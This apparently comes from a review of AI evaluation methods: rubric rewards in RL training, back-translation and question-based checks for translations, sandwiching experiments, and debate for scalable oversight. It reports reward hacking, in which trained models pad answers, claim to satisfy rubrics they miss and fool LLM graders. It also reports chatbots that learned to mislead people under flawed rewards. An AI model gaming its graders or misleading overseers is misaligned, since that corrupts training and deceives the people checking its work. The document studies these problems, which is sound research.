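*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested several rules with the same medical criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

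| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria, with credit only if the whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One mark for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the weighted sum made the model mention more medical items but give worse answers. The trained model responded to "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The researchers had also edited the original model's answers to see what the weighted sum rewarded. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed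 it.

So the combination rule can do a lot of damage, and changing the weights or shortening the answers didn't repair it. Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single mark from a judge that had read the whole list, so the experiment doesn't show that the strictest rule is best. Even these rules recovered less than 40% of the lost appropriateness. An LLM scored both measures, so the size of the decline might be different if human physicians scored them.

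Other researchers have used a veto. *CARE* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer breaks any hard rule and otherwise leaves it unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Its method improved average results on 15 tests with images by 0.8 to 1.7 points over checking only the final answer, but it also changed several things besides the veto.

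A veto may also leave many bad answers with the highest reward. *FACES* (2026), a study of emotional support chatbots, used groups of answers to the same prompt to compare rules for combining scores. An answer with a critical failure had the highest reward in 14.9% of groups under a weighted sum, and in 11.1% under a rule where low scores on key qualities could cut the whole reward.

### What the criteria leave out

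Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer needs, but they can't list every false or useless thing an answer might contain. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this gap in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong LLM grader, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the original model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

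Without the rubric, the judges rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or avoiding faults. LLM judges without a rubric can also be wrong, but their usual bias toward long answers can't explain why they chose the shorter ones here.

One way to catch faults is to add criteria for them. Early versions of Viswanathan and colleagues' model wrote overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself, so they added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without excess information. But Gunjal and colleagues got the same HealthBench score, 37.2%, with and without criteria for likely mistakes. They suggest that an LLM struggles to predict which mistakes a model will make.

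People who mark errors in a finished text, as in MQM, don't have to predict them. Wu and colleagues had workers mark errors in answers this way, and their model's factual errors decreased, which is direct evidence that marked errors can improve a reward. The idea that professional annotators and MQM's penalties would make rewards more reliable still comes from translation, and no experiment seems to have compared such a scheme with rubrics on the same questions.

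### When graders give credit too easily

A model can also learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without fulfilling its purpose. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that a model had just begun to meet, according to the grader used in training. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these newly met criteria early in training on the medical domain and 65% later. With the stronger grader GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

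Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of cases, they gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming one of two required warnings. In 35%, they credited something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29% they accepted content that was only loosely related. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder trick, in which a model increasingly claimed that its answer satisfied the rubric even when it left out the requested explanation.

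Better graders reduce the problem, and developers can make them harder to fool. *OPD Before RL* rescored suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote the text supporting each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria during training. Yu and colleagues had a program check exact details, such as a time or a number, instead of asking an LLM whether they were right. On answers designed to deceive it, their grader still gave undeserved credit in 18.0% of cases, compared with 21.2% without the program.

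Good style might also raise scores for criteria unrelated to style. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found such a halo effect when LLMs scored several qualities of student essays at once. Scoring each quality in a separate request halved the effect, and there was no convincing evidence that the LLMs were worse than trained people. However, the study tested essay marks rather than rewards, and there seems to be no equivalent test of the rubrics used in training.

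Scoring each criterion in a separate request may also conflict with the finding that one mark for a whole list of criteria works better than a sum of individual marks. Developers could have the judge check each criterion separately and then apply a rule in which serious errors determine the overall score.

Even physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. GPT-4.1, used as a grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. A veto based on one such verdict would sometimes reject a good answer, so developers may want several verdicts before applying a veto.

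### Is it worth the cost?

Marking errors does not always take longer than comparing answers. Workers in Wu and colleagues' study took about six minutes per question for either task, partly because comparing meant reading four answers. Checklists need no human labels, but grading answers against them takes a lot of computing. Viswanathan and colleagues needed about four days on eight high-end processors to grade answers to 130,000 instructions. Asking the judge for 5 scores per checklist item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half, but the trained model then improved less consistently on FollowBench.

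Expert rubrics are expensive because experts have to write new criteria for every question. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics an LLM wrote from a reference answer worked about as well as the physicians' own, which suggests that experts could write one good answer per question and leave most of the criteria to an LLM. The experts would still need to decide which errors, such as recommending aspirin before surgery, should fail an answer outright.

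## How can people check output they lack the skill to judge?

Experts can mark errors or write rubrics for developers, but someone using a translation often has no expert to ask. Suppose a doctor who reads only English wants to give a German patient the instruction "The patient should not take aspirin before surgery". The doctor knows what the translation should mean but can't read it, so this is a small case of scalable oversight.

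The nurse in the earlier examples could read the translation but not the source. The main user studies have tested people like the doctor, who could read only the source.

### Translating the translation back

Many people check a translation by having a program translate it back and comparing the result with what they wrote. If the German were missing the word "kein" (no), the back-translation would probably read "The patient should take aspirin before surgery", and the doctor would notice. The nurse couldn't use this method, because translating the English back would only produce more German.

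A back-translation can also mislead the doctor in two ways:

| Translation | Back-translation | Doctor's likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Matches the original | Accepts it, correctly |
| Right | Differs from the original | Rejects it, although it was right |
| Wrong | Differs from the original | Rejects it, correctly |
| Wrong | Matches the original | Accepts it, although it was wrong |

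Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gives examples of both failures from free online systems. "Select this link to look at our home page" became acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". "Tit for tat" became the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat", then came back unchanged.

Round-trip translation can hide an error if the system makes the same mistake in both directions. A system that confused the English "gift" with the German "Gift", which means poison, could offer a patient "ein Gift" and then translate it back as "a gift". An error can also stay hidden when the system copies a sentence instead of translating it, which *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2021) observed mainly in sentences made up of names. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of manuals for farm machinery, warns that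 the backward system can also recover the original content from a wrong translation.

Somers compared the BLEU scores of 20 translations with those of their back-translations and found a correlation of −0.04, so a back-translation's score did not help predict the translation's score. But BLEU gives credit for matching words even in scrambled sentences, and Somers wanted to repeat the test with human ratings.

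More recent results are better, at least for comparing whole systems. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, sent English texts through other languages and back, and had a language model mark the errors. The resulting ranking of six versions of three AI models correlated at 0.94 with ratings from Chatbot Arena's users. They also tested idioms, ambiguous words and other classic problems for back-translation, and concluded that modern models handle them well. Their main evidence is that models ranked about the same on these texts as on the others. But both rankings come from round trips, so a model whose errors disappeared in the translation back into English could rank too high on both.

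Finding individual bad translations is harder than ranking translation systems. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested back-translation as a way to find them among 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Reviewing the 600 translations rated riskiest would have caught 139 major errors, or 67% of the total, while the other 461 reviews would have found no major errors. The sample contained an unusually high share of risky translations, so false alarms would probably be more common in ordinary text.

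Another check, based on how unusual the source was and how the translation compared with other candidates, caught 147 major errors, but the first check had also caught 128 of them. Someone who reviewed everything that either check flagged would have found about 76% of the major errors. If the two checks had missed errors independently, the figure would have been about 90%.

### Physicians with two kinds of help

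Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, compared back-translation with quality estimation in a test of 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation was adequate and how much harm it could cause.

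The participants decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with it. In the second round, 35 of them saw a back-translation, also by Google Translate. The other 30 saw one of three labels based on a COMET quality estimation score: the translation was consistent with the source, kept most of its meaning, or kept only some of it.

Mehandru and colleagues weighted each decision by the physician's confidence, so that a fully confident mistake cost five times as much as a very hesitant one. On this measure, the labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translations made no significant difference, with 7.9 before and 8.6 after. But physicians with back-translations caught more of the dangerous errors. These are some of the sentences:

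| Sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid certain painkillers, including aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| How often to take two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Which epilepsy drugs to resume | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

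The labels probably explain much of this gap. Both high-risk translations had the middle label, which indicated that most of the meaning had survived. The life-threatening translation had the lowest label, and most physicians rejected it. The physicians seem to have trusted the labels, and so made errors where the labels were wrong.

Physicians who used back-translation did worse on the adequate translations than those with labels, perhaps because clumsy back-translations made good Chinese look wrong. A hospital might still prefer back-translation, because accepting a bad translation can injure the patient, while rejecting a good one may only mean waiting for an interpreter. The physicians had more confidence in the labels, at 2.6 out of 5 compared with 1.6 for back-translation.

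Confidence is a poor guide to whether an aid works. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, had 52 people write requests in English for translation into Czech or Estonian. Participants could reword a request until they were satisfied with it. Back-translations raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 4.15 out of 5, but the quality of the final translations hardly changed, at 4.17 and 4.24. (The published table gives the same 3.61 for another condition that it marks as significantly different, so the true starting point was probably lower and the gain in confidence larger.)

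### Asking the same questions of both texts

A doctor comparing two long English texts may overlook a missing "not". Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, try to make such differences easier to see. Their program lists the facts in the source and discards any that the source doesn't support. It then writes questions about the remaining facts, usually three or four per sentence, and answers each one twice, from the source and from the back-translation. For the aspirin instruction, the result might look like this:

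| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the instruction for? | The patient | The patient |
| When does it apply? | Before surgery | Before surgery |
| Should the patient take aspirin? | No | Yes |

The program can also turn the answers into a score:

AskQE score = (1/N) × Σ D(aᵢ, bᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, aᵢ and bᵢ are the two answers to question i, and D measures their similarity. If D is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the dangerous translation scores 0.67. The average makes the error look minor, whereas a doctor reading the table would see it at once.

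The table helps only if the program generates a question that exposes the error. For "What should the patient avoid?", an error-prone model might answer "aspirin" from both texts and miss the reversal. About 16% of the questions in one test set asked whether something was true, like the question about taking aspirin.

As an automatic filter for biomedical translations, AskQE was only slightly more accurate than a rule that accepted nearly all of them. Decisions based on AskQE's score matched professional error annotations in 75.75% of cases, compared with 60% to 69% for the other metrics. But a rule that rejected a translation only if more than five pairs of answers differed matched the annotations in 74.19% of cases. That rule must have accepted nearly every translation, because AskQE asked an average of only 3.4 questions about each.

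In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), Ki, Duh and Carpuat tested the question tables on people. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour. Ten of the 20 translations were safe and ten needed a bilingual person's review, according to five bilingual annotators. Participants made each decision alone, then again with one of four aids:

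| Aid | Correct final decisions | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

All the aids significantly improved accuracy except highlighting, which marked words in Spanish text that participants couldn't read. Explanations caused the most switches from a right judgment to a wrong one, yet participants rated them as helpful as back-translations and question tables. An explanation gives readers a verdict to accept or reject, while back-translations and question tables give them English texts or answers to compare.

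The question tables' lead over back-translation was not statistically significant. The people who received the tables had also done relatively well before seeing them, and the reported gain in accuracy was slightly larger for back-translation. In most groups, participants remained worse at spotting bad translations than at recognising good ones. The errors were made by altering correct translations, so the results may differ for mistakes that systems make on their own.

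These aids are probably weakest in the languages where people need them most. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, translators who didn't know which versions came from AI found clinically important errors in 7% of the AI's Spanish sections and 7% of the professionals'. In Somali, the figures were 92% for the AI and 13% for the professionals. A system this poor at translating into Somali may also be too poor at translating from it to produce a useful back-translation.

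### Sandwiching

Researchers studying machine translation can have bilingual experts grade users' decisions. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a similar arrangement for testing oversight of AI in general. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who grade the result at the end. Cotra called this sandwiching because the model's ability falls between the participants' and the experts'.

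In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version with answer keys instead of experts. Participants could chat with an AI assistant while answering difficult exam questions or questions about a story. The stories were about 5,000 words long, too long to read in the five minutes allowed for each question.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
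|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with unlimited time (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone. Some participants asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the story. Others asked about each possible answer in a fresh conversation and watched for contradictions. Both methods gave them something to check besides how convincing the model sounded.

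Participants still accepted some confident falsehoods. When their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right on only 81% of exam questions and 88% of story questions. Bowman and colleagues also told participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do in real oversight. The researchers left out the best participant from each of the two groups of five because those two people did better alone than the model did. This kept the model's ability between that of the participants and that of the experts, but it also removed people the model might not have helped.

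*READY or Not* (2026), which is about deploying AI agents in companies, cites evidence that a team of a person and an AI doesn't reliably beat its stronger member. The result depends on the reviewer's expertise and on how the two work together. The paper also warns that compulsory human oversight can give false assurance if the reviewers can't do the checking.

### Critics and debaters

People can ask another model to find faults instead of questioning the first one themselves. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw critiques written by a model. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise computer code, partly on bugs that people had inserted. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers working with the model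 caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

A critique is most useful if the reader can test it. A programmer can run the line of code that a critic says is faulty, but the doctor who can't read German would have to take a critic's word that "einnehmen" is the wrong verb.

Debate is meant to help with this problem by giving the critic an opponent. Two models argue for different answers and can point out each other's mistakes, and a less capable judge decides. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

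Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used difficult questions about stories that the judges couldn't see. The debaters and consultants could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The judges chose between two answers:

| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
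| A consultant | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. A persuasive debater defending the truth can quote the passage that refutes the other side, but when a consultant is wrong, there is no opponent to do this.

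Those judges mainly lacked information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested tasks in which the judge saw everything but had less skill than the debaters, including maths, logic and science questions. The judges were all AI models. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the judge couldn't see the article, but made little or no difference on most other tasks. Even where debate helped, judges did better if they could read the article.

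The doctor can see the German text but lacks the skill to judge it. Back-translation helps because it gives the doctor a task they can do, which is comparing two English texts. A debate about a maths proof doesn't necessarily give a judge who can't follow the proof a task they can do.

Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use chatbots. Consultants convinced the judge equally often whether they had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so training on the judge's decisions could reinforce the model's mistakes. In debates, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice, though slightly worse at accepting a right one. The experiments didn't train the debaters on the judges' decisions, so they don't show whether debaters would stay honest in training. (Wen and colleagues found that chatbots trained on a flawed reward became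 better at misleading people.)

Recent work has added more warnings than solutions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of how the chance of successful oversight depends on the ability gap between overseer and system. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that it is too early to rank debate against other methods for supervising AI agents, because the evidence for debate is mostly theoretical and there have been few large-scale tests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says there is no known documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

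### When no expert can grade the result

Translation studies and sandwiching experiments both depend on someone who eventually knows the right answer. Mehandru and colleagues knew that the quality labels missed dangerous errors only because bilingual physicians had read the Chinese. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that this is difficult for more advanced work because people need scalable oversight for tasks they struggle to evaluate, so they also struggle to tell whether the oversight has worked.

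Testing a method on easier tasks that experts can check, as sandwiching does, gives some evidence of whether it works. A method that fails on these tasks probably shouldn't be trusted on ones experts can't check. But success may not carry over to harder tasks, just as good results from back-translation in Spanish wouldn't justify relying on it in Somali.

Researchers can also plant errors and count how many the overseers catch. The researchers know where the planted errors are, even if no expert could find every natural one. Ki, Duh and Carpuat did this with translations, and McAleese and colleagues did it with code. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, especially when the system being checked has learned what its overseers miss.

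People can also check output without an expert by using a round trip. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) has a model edit a document, then asks it to undo the edit and compares the result with the original. The comparison doesn't require a correct version of the edited document. As with back-translation, a bad result doesn't show which step went wrong. The check could also miss a failure, since a model that ignored both instructions would return the document unchanged.

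Breaking a task into smaller questions can let a person judge parts of it that they otherwise couldn't, as in the aspirin table. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this works only if the smaller questions are easier to judge. In AI safety research, a smaller question might be how much an experiment reveals about whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts can disagree about that too, and if several pieces of research share the same mistake, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

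Later outcomes can settle some questions that nobody could judge at the time, such as whether a forecast was right or whether a new drug would work in a trial. But outcomes may take years, and some mistakes are too harmful to discover that way. Errors can also go unnoticed, since a patient who follows a wrong instruction about aspirin may still recover without bleeding.

Formal verification can give an answer sooner for work that people can state precisely. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, or confirm that a program meets its specification, however hard the work is for a person to follow. The check covers only the formal statement, so someone still has to decide whether that statement matches what people intended. This is a judgment of adequacy, in which the informal goal is the source and the formal statement is its translation.
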